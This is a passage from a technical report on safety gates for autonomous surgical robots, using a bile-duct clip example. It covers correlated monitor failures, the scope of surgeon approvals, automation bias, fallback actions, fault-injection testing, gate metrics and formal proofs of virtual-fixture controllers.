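A monitor that uses the same image as the planner can make the same error. If fat covers the junction of the ducts, both networks may mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct. The planner then proposes a motion with high confidence, and the scene looks familiar, so neither type of score rises. FIPER reuses the policy's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. Huang and colleagues use one pretrained encoder for both the policy and the detector. Sharing an encoder saves data and computing time, but if the encoder discards the detail that distinguishes the two ducts, neither network can recover it.

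Suppose the planner targets the wrong duct in 1 of 200 clips, and the monitor misses 5% of these errors when the two fail independently. A wrong-duct motion then passes both in 1 of 4,000 clips. If half of the planner's errors come from a misleading image that also misleads the monitor, the monitor misses 52.5% of them, and a wrong-duct motion passes both in 1 of 381 clips. A team should therefore measure how often the monitor fails when the planner is wrong, because overall accuracy does not measure this overlap. The surgeon sees the same image, so the surgeon's confirmation of the anatomy is not a fully independent check either.

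Independent sensing can reduce the overlap. In fluorescence imaging, the team injects indocyanine green, a dye that the liver passes into the bile. The bile ducts then glow under near-infrared light, which can distinguish them from fat that looks similar in an ordinary image. The gate could compare the glowing ducts with the map and block the jaws from closing if the two don't match.

Both ducts contain bile, so both can glow under fluorescence imaging, and the software still has to tell them apart by where they join. Thick or inflamed tissue can hide the signal, a stone can keep the dye out of the cystic duct, and a dirty lens affects both kinds of image. The evidence for combining fluorescence with learned recognition is also limited. The systematic review lists a study with a single patient.

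X-ray imaging with a contrast agent in the bile ducts depends less on the endoscope, but it interrupts the operation and shows the anatomy at only one moment. Joint and force sensors work continuously and do not depend on images. They can detect when the instrument meets unexpected resistance, but they cannot identify a duct.

### Why these checks are harder to assure

To test a geometric check, an engineer can place an instrument 5 mm from a no-go zone, measure the distance and compare it with the gate's result. Checks of anatomy often have no such measurement to compare against. In 27% of the training videos that the challenge's panel rejected, one of the three experts accepted the critical view. Xiang and colleagues also point out that no dataset for the critical view records bile duct injuries, so researchers can measure whether a check agrees with experts but not whether it prevents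 harm.

Testing a monitor on rare errors also requires a lot of data. If a monitor catches every error in n independent tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, a team would need to test the monitor on about 3,000 wrong-duct proposals without a miss. If the planner makes one such proposal in every 200 clips, collecting that many in normal use would take about 600,000 clips.

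Each planner update can make part of this evidence obsolete. If a retrained policy moves the instruments differently, the scores in successful runs change, and the team has to collect new runs and recalculate the thresholds. The team also has to check whether the new policy's errors still trigger the monitor. The 20 mm/s speed limit does not need to be recalculated or rechecked, because it applies to any motion regardless of the policy.

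## What the surgeon authorises and what happens after a refusal

Software cannot yet reliably tell the cystic duct from the main bile duct, so in the clip example the surgeon identifies the duct, marks the site and permits the clip. A team has to specify this permission as precisely as a speed limit, including what it covers and when it lapses. The team also has to choose a fallback for each refusal.

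### Forms of approval

A surgeon can approve a whole plan, a single step, or a single irreversible act. With hold-to-run control, the surgeon approves motion for as long as they press a pedal or switch. The table applies each form of approval to the clip example, with illustrative limits.

| What the surgeon approves | What the surgeon must see | When the approval lapses | What the gate binds it to |
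|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | Every target and path, drawn on the current anatomy | The tissue has shifted more than 3 mm since planning | The exact contents of the plan |
| One step, such as the approach | The target, the corridor around the path and the no-go zones | After 15 seconds, or when the tracker loses the mark | The mark, the corridor and the speed limit |
| One irreversible act, such as closing the jaws | Both jaw tips and the full width of the duct, live | After 2 seconds, or if the tip moves more than 1 mm relative to the duct | One clip at one site |
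| Continued motion (hold-to-run) | The live image and the next second of the path | When the surgeon releases the pedal | Nothing, unless the surgeon has also approved a step |

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research robot that sews two ends of bowel together, shows how plan approval can work on soft tissue. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in live pigs. The robot waited for a pause in breathing, measured the tissue surface and generated two suture plans. It discarded any plan if it predicted that the tool would collide with the tissue. The operator then chose between evenly spaced stitches and a version with extra stitches in the corners.

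After each stitch, STAR took a new image. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm from its planned position, the robot prompted the operator to start and approve a new plan. Otherwise it suggested reusing the old one. If a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the position slightly and repeated the stitch. The robot completed more than 83% of the suturing autonomously, compared with 57.8% for an earlier version whose operator monitored every sub-step. The newer robot also had better tracking and planning, so the form of approval probably explains little of the gain.

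The gate can bind an approval to a fixed plan like STAR's by storing the plan's integrity code when the surgeon approves it and refusing any plan with a different code. The console should display the plan from the gate's copy. If the display comes from the planner service instead, the surgeon could approve a path that differs from the one the gate will allow.

A learned policy has no fixed plan for the surgeon to approve. In the clip example, it sends a new chunk every 300 ms, or about 33 in a ten-second approach, which is too fast for a surgeon to inspect each path. The surgeon can only approve limits that every chunk must respect, such as a corridor 5 mm wide that ends within 3 mm of the mark. The approval record should contain these limits, the model version and an expiry time. It should also contain the capture time of the image on the surgeon's screen, so that the gate can reject an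 approval based on a frozen picture, and a single-use number, so that the gate cannot accept one approval for two clips. If the surgeon can correct the robot in ordinary language, as in SRT-H, each correction should cancel the earlier approval.

Moving tissue limits how long any approval can last. A duct that moves at 5 mm/s travels 3 mm in 0.6 seconds, so an approval tied to a fixed point in space is almost useless. An approval tied to a mark that follows the tissue lasts longer, but it can also become wrong. If an assistant lets go of the gallbladder, the mark may stay on the cystic duct while the main bile duct moves closer to it. The approval should also lapse when the distance between the two ducts changes by more than a set amount.

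### Hold-to-run control

The Steady-Hand Eye Robot, a research robot for retinal surgery, already has a pedal of this kind. According to *Robotic Retinal Surgery Impacts on Scleral Forces*, the robot locks the instrument when the surgeon releases the pedal and frees it gradually as the surgeon presses down. The surgeon can also detach the instrument or press an emergency button. The surgeon's hand guides the tool on this robot, but a pedal could set the maximum speed of a planner's motion in the same way.

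*A novel affordable user interface for robotic surgery training* explains that pressing the da Vinci's clutch pedal disconnects the instruments so that the surgeon can reposition the handles. A surgeon used to this pedal might press a hold-to-run pedal to stop the robot, and so keep it moving. The clutch should therefore stop autonomous motion too. Many industrial robots have a three-position switch that allows motion only in the middle position, because a startled person may squeeze harder instead of letting go. A surgical pedal could work the same way.

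With hold-to-run control, a surgeon can't release the control quickly enough to stop a sudden error. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, eight people took about 0.75 seconds on average to respond to errors of a powered brace. They knew that errors would come, so a surgeon is unlikely to be faster. At its normal limit of 20 mm/s, the clip applier travels 15 mm in that time, and braking adds another 1 mm. A gate in the server stops it within 2 mm. For the surgeon to stop it within 3 mm, the robot would have to move at just under 4 mm/s.

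A pressed pedal doesn't prove that the surgeon is paying attention. The da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer, and a gate should require that signal as well. Even then, the surgeon may be looking at another part of the image.

### How clinical robots divide authority

Bone-cutting robots divide authority in several ways. *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty* distinguishes three:

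- Under autonomous control, the robot cuts without a human hand on the tool.
- Under haptic control, the surgeon moves the tool and the robot arm holds it within the planned boundary.
- Under boundary control, the surgeon also moves the tool, but the robot can only switch off the cutter at the boundary and does not restrain the hand.

The surgeon's approval covers much more in autonomous systems than in robots that restrain the surgeon's hand. According to *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty*, the surgeon plans the cuts and exposes the knee, and the robot can then complete the surgery without further input. The surgeon keeps an emergency switch and can still adjust the plan. Robots that restrain the surgeon's hand need constant input, according to *Alignment options and robotics in total knee arthroplasty*. *Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room* reports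 that only the surgeon can start a motorised tool on these robots, though some systems cut its power automatically near a critical structure.

Approving a whole plan works for bone largely because the bone stays in place while the robot cuts. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes the sequence for a knee replacement. The surgeon plans on a CT scan, fixes trackers to both bones, and checks that the scan matches the real knee. The team then clamps the knee rigidly to the robot. While the robot mills the bone, the surgeon protects the surrounding soft tissue, which the clamp does not hold still. No comparable clamp exists for a bile duct, so the clip applier needs narrower approvals that expire sooner.

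In Aquablation, a robot treats an enlarged prostate by removing soft tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon outlines the tissue to be removed on an ultrasound image, then watches the jet on live ultrasound and can stop it with a foot pedal. The approved plan is a fixed shape, as it is for bone, but live imaging lets the surgeon notice when the tissue no longer matches the plan.

Intuitive (2026) presented its plans for autonomy in July. Supervised autonomy is the last of the plans' five layers, after data, insights, guidance during surgery and augmented dexterity. The company describes supervised autonomy as AI that extends the surgeon's capability "while preserving surgeon accountability and control" and calls it a longer-term vision. The announcement does not specify what the surgeon would approve or how often.

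Others use the term more specifically. In *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, it means that the surgeon remains in charge of decisions but is less involved in carrying them out. Saeidi and colleagues cite a scale on which a robot with supervised autonomy completes most of a procedure and makes low-level decisions itself. Intuitive's description would fit both a robot that needs approval for every clip and one that removes a gallbladder after a single approval. An assessor therefore has to ask which acts need approval and what happens if the surgeon does not respond.

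### Over-reliance on the robot's proposal

A safety argument that relies on the surgeon to catch the planner's errors holds only if surgeons reject wrong proposals. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment by Morais and colleagues that tested this with 19 surgeons and 20 still images from robotic gallbladder removals. A mock AI marked where to cut. The surgeons accepted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones (43 of 71).

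If surgeons judged clip sites equally well and the planner chose the wrong duct in 1 of 200 clips, about 1 in 250 approved clips would still be on the wrong duct, and surgeons would have rejected nearly a quarter of the correct clips. To reach the combined miss rate of 1 in 50 assumed in the hazard analysis, the gate could miss at most about 1 wrong duct in 30, and its misses would have to be independent of the surgeon's.

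The experiment may overstate the problem, because a surgeon in a real operation can move the camera, pull on the tissue and remember the dissection. But experienced readers of medical images make similar errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct readings from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A surgical planner would have to be wrong much less often than this to be usable, and rare errors may be even harder to notice.

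*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept wrong recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* suggests that repeated acceptance can turn active reasoning into passive confirmation. Neither paper measures these effects, but their arguments are consistent with the mammogram study, in which ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust.

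Surgeons can also miss an injury after it has happened. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real injuries and recorded any they noticed. Those with a certificate in endoscopic skill had a recognition rate of 84.6% without an AI overlay and 70.4% with one. The difference was not statistically significant, and less qualified surgeons did better with the overlay. The Behind the Knife podcast episode *journal review in minimally invasive surgery robotic cholecystectomy and bile duct injury* cites a review in which surgeons recognised only 25% of bile duct injuries when they occurred, and identified the problem early enough to limit the injury in just 6% of cases. Inspecting a clip before cutting is therefore worthwhile, but a manufacturer should not assume that this check catches most errors.

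It is better for the surgeon to mark the duct before the console displays the planner's choice. The surgeon then cannot copy a wrong suggestion, and the gate can refuse the clip if the surgeon's mark and the planner's site are more than 3 mm apart. Marking first does not help if confusing anatomy leads the surgeon and the planner to the same wrong site, but it should catch more planner errors than asking the surgeon to accept or reject a displayed site.

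### Noticing a problem and taking over

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes two ways to start a takeover. The supervisor can decide when to step in, which requires constant monitoring and correct predictions of the robot's next move, or the robot can request a takeover when its uncertainty is high, which works only if it detects its own failures. A surgical robot needs both, because learned failure detectors miss too many failures to be used alone.

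Supervisors who know a robot well may also take longer to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising mobile robots relied on clear signs of trouble, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover by itself. Waiting is sensible when a stuck robot only wastes time, but it could be harmful when a surgical instrument is pulling on a vessel.

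Direct evidence on takeover in autonomous surgery is scarce. The closest test, reported in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025), used a da Vinci console for simulated driving, with the handles serving as a steering wheel. Fifteen people typed on a phone with their heads outside the viewer while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded and control passed to the participant, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. Some alarms were false.

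The average takeover took 2.7 to 2.8 seconds, and there were many collisions, mostly with the kerb. People who took over faster did not have fewer collisions, but in two of the four scenarios, people who understood the situation better did. Practice improved this understanding but not the takeover time. The study had only 15 participants, none of whom were operating on a patient, so the exact times may not transfer to surgery. Even so, a team should test both how fast the surgeon takes over and whether the surgeon understands the situation afterwards.

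*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports 20 trials in which an operator expected to take over an industrial robot. The operator needed 3 to 10 seconds from stopping the robot to controlling it effectively by hand. For non-urgent takeovers in cars, Levendovics and colleagues cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

People can also be wrong about who is in control. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* reports a driving study in which the automation had to intervene in most takeovers, yet most participants thought they had managed on their own. Two or three participants failed to react to each takeover request. A surgical console should therefore label each instrument in the viewer as controlled by the surgeon, controlled by the planner, or stopped.

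A surgeon's supervision does not protect adequately against fast errors and protects only weakly against a plausible but wrong target. It is more useful when the robot has stopped safely and the surgeon has time to examine the tissue, so the gate has to create those conditions.

### Fallback actions

The right fallback after a refusal depends mainly on what the instrument is holding.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Possible harm |
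|---|---|---|
| Brake | The arm is moving through free space | Stops a needle or jaw halfway through its task |
| Hold position | The instrument is empty | Moving tissue pulls against a rigid instrument |
| Limit force and give way | The instrument holds tissue that moves with breathing | A retracted organ may slip back and hide the site |
| Open the jaws | A grasper holds slack tissue | Releases a bleeding vessel or drops a half-closed clip |
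| Withdraw along the entry path | The instrument is empty and the path is still clear | Drags tissue, or a needle, along with it |
| Hand over to the surgeon | The instrument is in a stable state | The surgeon may need several seconds and may misunderstand the situation |

The team should assign a fallback to each surgical step in advance and store it in the gate or motion stack, since the planner may have crashed by the time the robot needs the fallback. The fallback can be a sequence, as when a grasper on slack bowel brakes, opens and then withdraws, but an instrument holding a vessel shut has to stay in place until the surgeon takes over.

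A team also needs criteria for abandoning the robot. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two gallbladder removals in live animals, for which the team set three such criteria in advance: unstable circulation in the animal, inadequate view or space, and technical limits that prevented safe completion. During the two operations, the team paused five times for more than three minutes each to recalibrate the robot or move its base or arms. A fallback that requires moving the robot's base can therefore take minutes, which is too long if a patient is bleeding.

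### When standing still does harm

Suppose a grasper holds a small artery, breathing moves the tissue by 5 mm, and the tissue resists with 0.5 N per millimetre. A rigid hold adds 2.5 N of tension, which might tear the artery. With a force limit of 1 N, the instrument would give way after 2 mm and follow the tissue for the remaining 3 mm. But many robots estimate force from outside the body, and friction in the trocar distorts the estimate, so the team has to test the limit at the instrument tip.

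A refusal in the middle of a stitch causes a different problem because the needle's point is inside the tissue. If the robot holds the needle rigidly while the tissue moves, the needle can widen the hole into a slit. Pulling a curved needle straight back also tears tissue, because the needle has to leave along its own arc. STAR synchronises its tool with the breathing motion, but a refusal can outlast the pause between breaths. At 14 breaths a minute, the rate Saeidi and colleagues used to bench-test their breathing detector, a new breath starts every 4.3 seconds. The needle holder should therefore give way to the tissue until the surgeon takes over.

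During active bleeding, the patient needs someone to act. At an invented rate of 100 ml a minute, the patient loses about 17 ml of blood during a ten-second takeover. That is a small loss for an adult, but the blood can hide the source of the bleeding. The gate should stop only the planner's motion and leave the endoscope, suction and the surgeon's other instruments working. The surgeon must also be able to take control without first acknowledging the alarm or resetting the planner.

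### The planner falls silent with the clip half closed

If the closing movement is a fixed routine in the motion stack, a planner crash does not interrupt it. The timeline below covers the harder design, in which the planner also commands the jaws. It starts when the last chunk, which is based on an image that is now 183 ms old, reaches the gate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The last chunk arrives and the planner crashes |
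| 300 ms | The next chunk fails to arrive; the robot continues with the old one |
| 367 ms | The steps expire, 550 ms after image capture; the gate orders a stop with the jaws half closed |
| By 467 ms | The arm has stopped; it now gives way to the tissue, and the jaws keep their angle |
| 500 ms | An alarm sounds, and the console displays "planner silent, clip half closed" |
| About 1.3 s | The earliest likely reaction from the surgeon |
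| About 3–10 s | The surgeon has effective control, if takeover is as fast as in the bolting trials |

The jaws keep their angle because the alternatives depend on the type of clip. A metal clip bends permanently, so opening the jaws would leave a bent clip hanging on the duct. A plastic locking clip doesn't hold until it latches and usually springs back before then, so the robot could release it. Finishing the closure makes sense if the surgeon has approved this clip, the tracker still shows it on the mark and the duct lies fully between the jaws. A fixed closing routine can check these conditions without the planner. If any of them is uncertain, the jaws should keep their angle, since the arm can follow the movement from the two or three breaths the patient will take within ten seconds.

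Before the surgeon takes over, the console has to align the handle with the instrument, because the robot has moved while the surgeon's hands were elsewhere and the two may point in different directions. If they differ by 30 degrees and the jaws are 10 mm long, suddenly turning the instrument to match the handle would swing the jaw tips by about 5 mm. The console should therefore turn only the handle. The handle and instrument need not match in position, because the console can start from their current positions and copy only the handle's further movement.

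The grip needs separate alignment. If the surgeon's fingers are open when control passes to the handles, the jaws will open and drop the clip. The jaws should start to follow only after the surgeon squeezes the handle to match their angle. Control can then pass when the head sensor detects the surgeon and the surgeon confirms the takeover. The surgeon then closes or removes the clip.

The alarm should include details that help the surgeon decide, such as why the robot stopped, what the jaws are holding and the estimated force. In a commentary published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University argues that human-robot teams need shared awareness of the situation and clear communication of clinical intent. A general warning such as "system error" would not provide either of these.

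### Switching autonomy back on

After the surgeon has dealt with the clip, the planner may have restarted and be ready to continue. The gate should allow this only under the following conditions:

- The jaws are empty or hold a new, fully open clip.
- The log identifies the cause of the stop, and the planner is running an approved model version.
- The planner has sent valid, recent chunks for ten seconds while the gate blocked them all.
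- The gate has rejected a harmful test proposal, with no connection to the motors.
- The surgeon has selected the next step, marked the site on a new image and given a new approval.
- The surgeon restarts autonomous motion with a separate control, so that pressing the hold-to-run pedal is not enough.

After a stop, the surgeon has to select the step again because the scene has changed. A restarted planner might still be set to clip the duct and propose a second clip on top of the first. Any approval given before the stop should lapse, even if the mark still appears to be in the right place.

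These conditions would be excessive if applied after every refusal. When STAR missed a stitch, the operator adjusted its position, repeated the stitch and let the robot continue, which is reasonable if the software is working normally. A brief refusal because of smoke might need only a clear image and a new press of the pedal. A crash is more serious, and if the planner stops sending output a second time in the same operation, the surgeon should finish without it, because restarting has evidently not fixed the fault.

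## Testing the gate

By design, the clip applier stops within 2 mm and the gate rejects any chunk that is too old, but an overloaded computer, a loose cable or a coding error could prevent either. Testing should start with timing, because a gate that reacts late distorts the results of every other test. The team then injects faults, and finally tests the planner and gate together on surgical tasks. The pass limits below are illustrative, like the rest of the clip example.

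### Timing under load

Average reaction times can hide dangerous delays. Suppose the check at the setpoint input normally takes 0.2 ms but takes 50 ms in 1 cycle out of 100,000. The average rises by only half a microsecond, but at 1 kHz such a delay occurs about every 100 seconds, and the tip can travel 1 mm during each one.

The team should therefore record the longest time as well as the average, under the heaviest load the system will face. The planner should run at full speed while the computers record video, the network carries its heaviest traffic and the hardware is at operating temperature. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from driving, in which a control loop's worst-case execution time has to stay within its limit in every scenario. For the setpoint layer, engineers can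 also calculate an upper bound on the execution time from all the paths through the program and a model of the processor. This is practical for a short program on a simple processor, but not for a server with a general-purpose operating system.

To measure the time from violation to standstill, an engineer sends a command that breaks a limit and, at the same moment, switches on a light. A high-speed camera films the light and the instrument tip. The camera does not depend on the robot's clocks or logs, which an overloaded computer could distort.

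| Layer | Speed at the violation | Longest time to standstill | Longest travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint input | 20 mm/s | 101 ms | 1.02 mm |
| Server | 20 mm/s | 150 ms | 2.0 mm |
| Safety processor | 30 mm/s | 181 ms | 3.2 mm |

The gate passes if none of the 300 stops per layer exceeds these limits and the setpoint check misses no deadline in eight hours (28.8 million cycles).

The backup emergency stop needs its own test. According to *Raven* (2019), the Raven robots have a watchdog timer that monitors the control software and a separate hardware controller that forces an emergency stop when the software fails. On such a robot, an engineer should halt the software during start-up, with the pedal up, and with the pedal down, and check that the robot stops each time.

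### Injecting faults

Most faults are too rare for a team to wait for them, so it has to cause them on purpose.

| Fault | How to inject it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stale chunk | Hold a chunk back until its image is 600 ms old | The robot starts none of its steps |
| Repeated chunk | Send the same chunk twice | The copy does not change the motion |
| Reordered chunks | Deliver chunk 8 before chunk 7 | The gate discards chunk 7 |
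| Malformed chunk | Leave out a step or replace a position with an invalid number | The gate refuses the chunk and keeps running |
| Shifted coordinate frame | Turn the recorded camera pose by 10 degrees | The gate refuses the chunk |
| Dead planner | Kill the process, unplug the cable, or freeze the process with its connection open | The tip travels at most 2.3 mm after the next chunk was due |
| Wrong model version | Load an outdated network | The robot does not move |

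A gate that refuses a motion if its speed is above 20 mm/s will pass a motion whose speed is "not a number", because in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. The code should instead accept a motion only if its speed is at most 20 mm/s.

The coordinate frame test should also include small errors. A 10-degree error puts the target well outside the permitted 3 mm around the surgeon's mark, but a 1-degree error moves a target 100 mm away by only 1.7 mm, and the gate would let the jaws close. The team can increase the error in small steps to find the smallest one the gate catches, which is about 1.7 degrees here. An error just below that moves the tip by almost 3 mm, more than the 2 mm the no-go margin allows for map error.

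The gate should check the model version by comparing a hash of the network file with the expected hash. If a person types in the version instead, an outdated file can carry the current label, so the test should include a mislabeled file.

A fault with no visible effect doesn't prove that the gate works. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* describes 2,146 fault-injection experiments on a Raven II replaying a recorded surgical movement. Most of the faults never showed up in the results, some because the false values lay within the normal range and others because the system crashed before logging their effect. A separate recorder should therefore confirm that each fault reached the gate. The experiments also included faults injected during initialisation, a phase that a team could easily forget.

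Yasar and Alemzadeh offer a public simulator that combines the Raven II's control software with a fault injection tool. The tool changes the tip position or the grasper angle in recorded trajectories and sends the altered data to the control software. This is a good way to test geometric limits, but a team would have to add the message faults listed in the table.

Finally, the team should repeat the tests with each layer of the gate switched off. For instance, if the server is down and the planner proposes 50 mm/s, the setpoint layer has to stop the robot by itself.

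### Simulation and bench trials

The planner and the gate need to be tested together because a refusal by the gate can put the planner in situations its training did not cover. Replaying recorded chunks through the gate would not reveal this effect.

Simulation is a cheap way to test rare or dangerous situations, such as sudden bleeding. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which applies to whole autonomous systems, includes checks on whether the tests cover every safety requirement, the range of operating conditions and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and unlikely but dangerous events. Three settings each for lighting, smoke, camera angle, breathing and duct length give 243 combinations. A simulator can run them all, while a bench trial can include every pair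 of settings in as few as 11 set-ups.

Hawkins and colleagues warn in the AMLAS guidance that simulators often neglect sensor noise and that friction from wear is hard to simulate. In surgery, soft tissue and reflections from wet surfaces are probably at least as hard to simulate. Hardware-in-the-loop testing closes part of the gap between simulation and reality by connecting the real gate and motion stack to simulated images and tissue.

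The gate passes the simulation test if, in all 243 combinations, the tip stays out of the no-go zones and the jaws close only within 3 mm of the mark. The team also has to show that the simulator is realistic. The team could repeat the 11 bench set-ups in simulation and require the gate to make the same decisions as it did on the bench, with stopping points that agree to within 0.5 mm.

Bench trials test the gate first on phantoms and then on animal tissue. The gate passes if it blocks every harmful proposal, causes at most one needless stop in ten minutes of motion, and lowers task success by no more than five percentage points.

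Hawkins and colleagues also describe shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established one stays in control. A surgeon could operate by remote control while the planner proposes motions and the gate accepts or rejects them, with neither connected to the motors. This tests the gate on living tissue without adding risk. But the images follow the surgeon's movements, so shadow deployment can't show how the planner would respond to a rejection.

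### Four measures of a gate

The results of these trials fit into four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Harmful proposals that the gate passes, as a share of all harmful proposals |
| Needless refusals | Harmless proposals that the gate refuses, as a share of all harmless proposals |
| Intervention rate | Proposals that the gate alters or refuses, as a share of all proposals |
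| Task success | Attempts completed without a violation, as a share of all attempts, with and without the gate |

In a simulator, the team can identify needless refusals by saving the state at each refusal and running the refused motion from that state without the gate. If the motion violates no safety constraint, the refusal was needless. A bench trial cannot be rewound, so experts have to judge the recorded motion proposals without knowing what the gate decided.

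A gate can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a team runs 1,000 attempts with one proposal each and deliberately makes 50 of the proposals harmful. Without a gate, only the 950 harmless attempts succeed, so task success is 95%. A refused attempt counts as a failure.

| Gate | Missed hazards | Needless refusals | Intervention rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 of 50 (2%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 6.8% | 93.1% |
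| Strict | 0 of 50 (0%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 24% | 76% |
| Lax | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 2.5% | 95% |
| Misdirected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 950 (4.2%) | 5% | 91% |

The strict gate blocks every harmful proposal but also prevents a fifth of the good clips. The lax gate has the highest task success but lets through half of the harmful proposals. The misdirected gate intervenes in 5% of attempts, the same share that is harmful, but mostly in the wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would hide most of these differences, because the balanced gate makes the right decision in 98% of attempts and the lax gate in 97.5%. The same problem occurs in published results. With the barrier filter of Hu and colleagues, the diffusion policy rarely collided but completed fewer than half of its tasks safely.

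### A proof for a skull-base robot

Unlike tests, which can cover only some of the possible motions, a mathematical proof can cover all of them, at least within a model. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, analysed an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where the eye sockets, ear canals, major arteries and nerves lie close together (Carnegie Mellon, 2013).

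The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and the robot converts the force of the surgeon's hand into a velocity. Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the permitted region with flat planes, which act as virtual fixtures. An early version of the controller slowed the tool in every direction near a plane, even when the surgeon was pulling away. Its designers therefore wrote a new rule that reduces only the motion perpendicular to the plane:

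v′ = v − (1 − d/D)(v·n)n

Here v is the velocity before the correction, d is the distance to the plane, D is the width of the zone where the tool slows down, and n is a unit vector that points from the plane to the safe side. At the plane, d is zero and the rule removes all motion towards it. If there are several planes, the controller applies the rule to each in turn.

Kouskoulas and colleagues modelled the controller and the tool's motion in differential dynamic logic, which can describe program steps and continuous movement together. They wanted to prove that a tool that starts on the safe side of every plane stays there, whatever the surgeon does. They proved this for one plane and a controller that reacts instantly. But the real controller can take up to 18.2 ms to react, and a fast tool could cross the whole slow zone in that time, so they changed the controller to predict the motion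 over the next cycle.

The predictive version was safe for one plane but not for several, because when two planes meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the tool through the other. For example, if the angle is 30 degrees and the tip is in the corner, moving at 20 mm/s along the first plane towards the edge where they meet, it approaches the second plane at 10 mm/s. When the controller removes that component, the tip moves through the first plane at 8.7 mm/s and is 0.16 mm beyond it after one 18.2 ms cycle. The designers had noticed that the calculation gave odd results at acute angles but did not know whether this mattered in practice.

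The corrected controller multiplies the whole velocity by one factor between 0 and 1, the smallest that any plane requires. The direction of motion stays the same, so the correction for one plane can't push the tool through another. In the 30-degree corner, the factor is zero and the tool stops. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this design safe for any number of planes in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes.

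A surgical gate that corrects a motion for one no-go zone at a time could have the same flaw, such as in a narrow gap between the liver and the main bile duct. A quadratic programme avoids this flaw by handling all zones at once. The team should test either kind of gate on sharp corners.

The proof models the tool as a point, so the shaft could still hit something. It assumes that the planes do not move, the position measurements are exact, and the robot follows each velocity command perfectly. It also assumes that the surgeon's force changes only at a steady rate within each cycle, and it uses a constant in place of the nonlinear factor by which the real robot scales that force. The proof covers the algorithm, not the code that implements it. A separate proof, listed in *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems*, covers whether programs in a surgical robot library exchange fresh and uncorrupted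 data. Neither proof can show that the surgeon placed the planes correctly. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues recommend using formal methods for autonomous systems with caution and only in combination with testing.

### Proofs about learned controllers

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the learned controllers themselves. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same family of logic to neural networks. In surgery, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) examines a policy that pulls fat away from a simulated kidney to expose a tumour. A verification tool checks the policy against predefined safety rules without running the policy.

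However, this policy receives the joint angles and tissue position directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) notes that the policy therefore depends on accurate measurements of both and performs poorly when the patient moves. If the measured tissue position is wrong, the proof still holds for the measured values, but the instrument may be in the wrong place.

In *Vancomycert*, a more recent medical example, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on synthetic data to choose antibiotic doses. They verified a property of its inputs and outputs that implies the automated dosing never exceeds the upper limit of the safe range, however long the treatment lasts. Such a proof is possible because equations describe how a drug builds up in the body and leaves it. No comparable equation describes how the cystic duct will look through an endoscope, so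 for now proofs are much better suited to the gate's geometric checks than to a planner that works from images.

### What failure-free trials prove

Suppose a gate fails with probability p in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

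n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 12,500 | about 37,400 |

The documentation for the Python library `reliability` gives the same figure, 2,995. For small p, the formula is close to 3/p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons, based on a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns them not to call a technique safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

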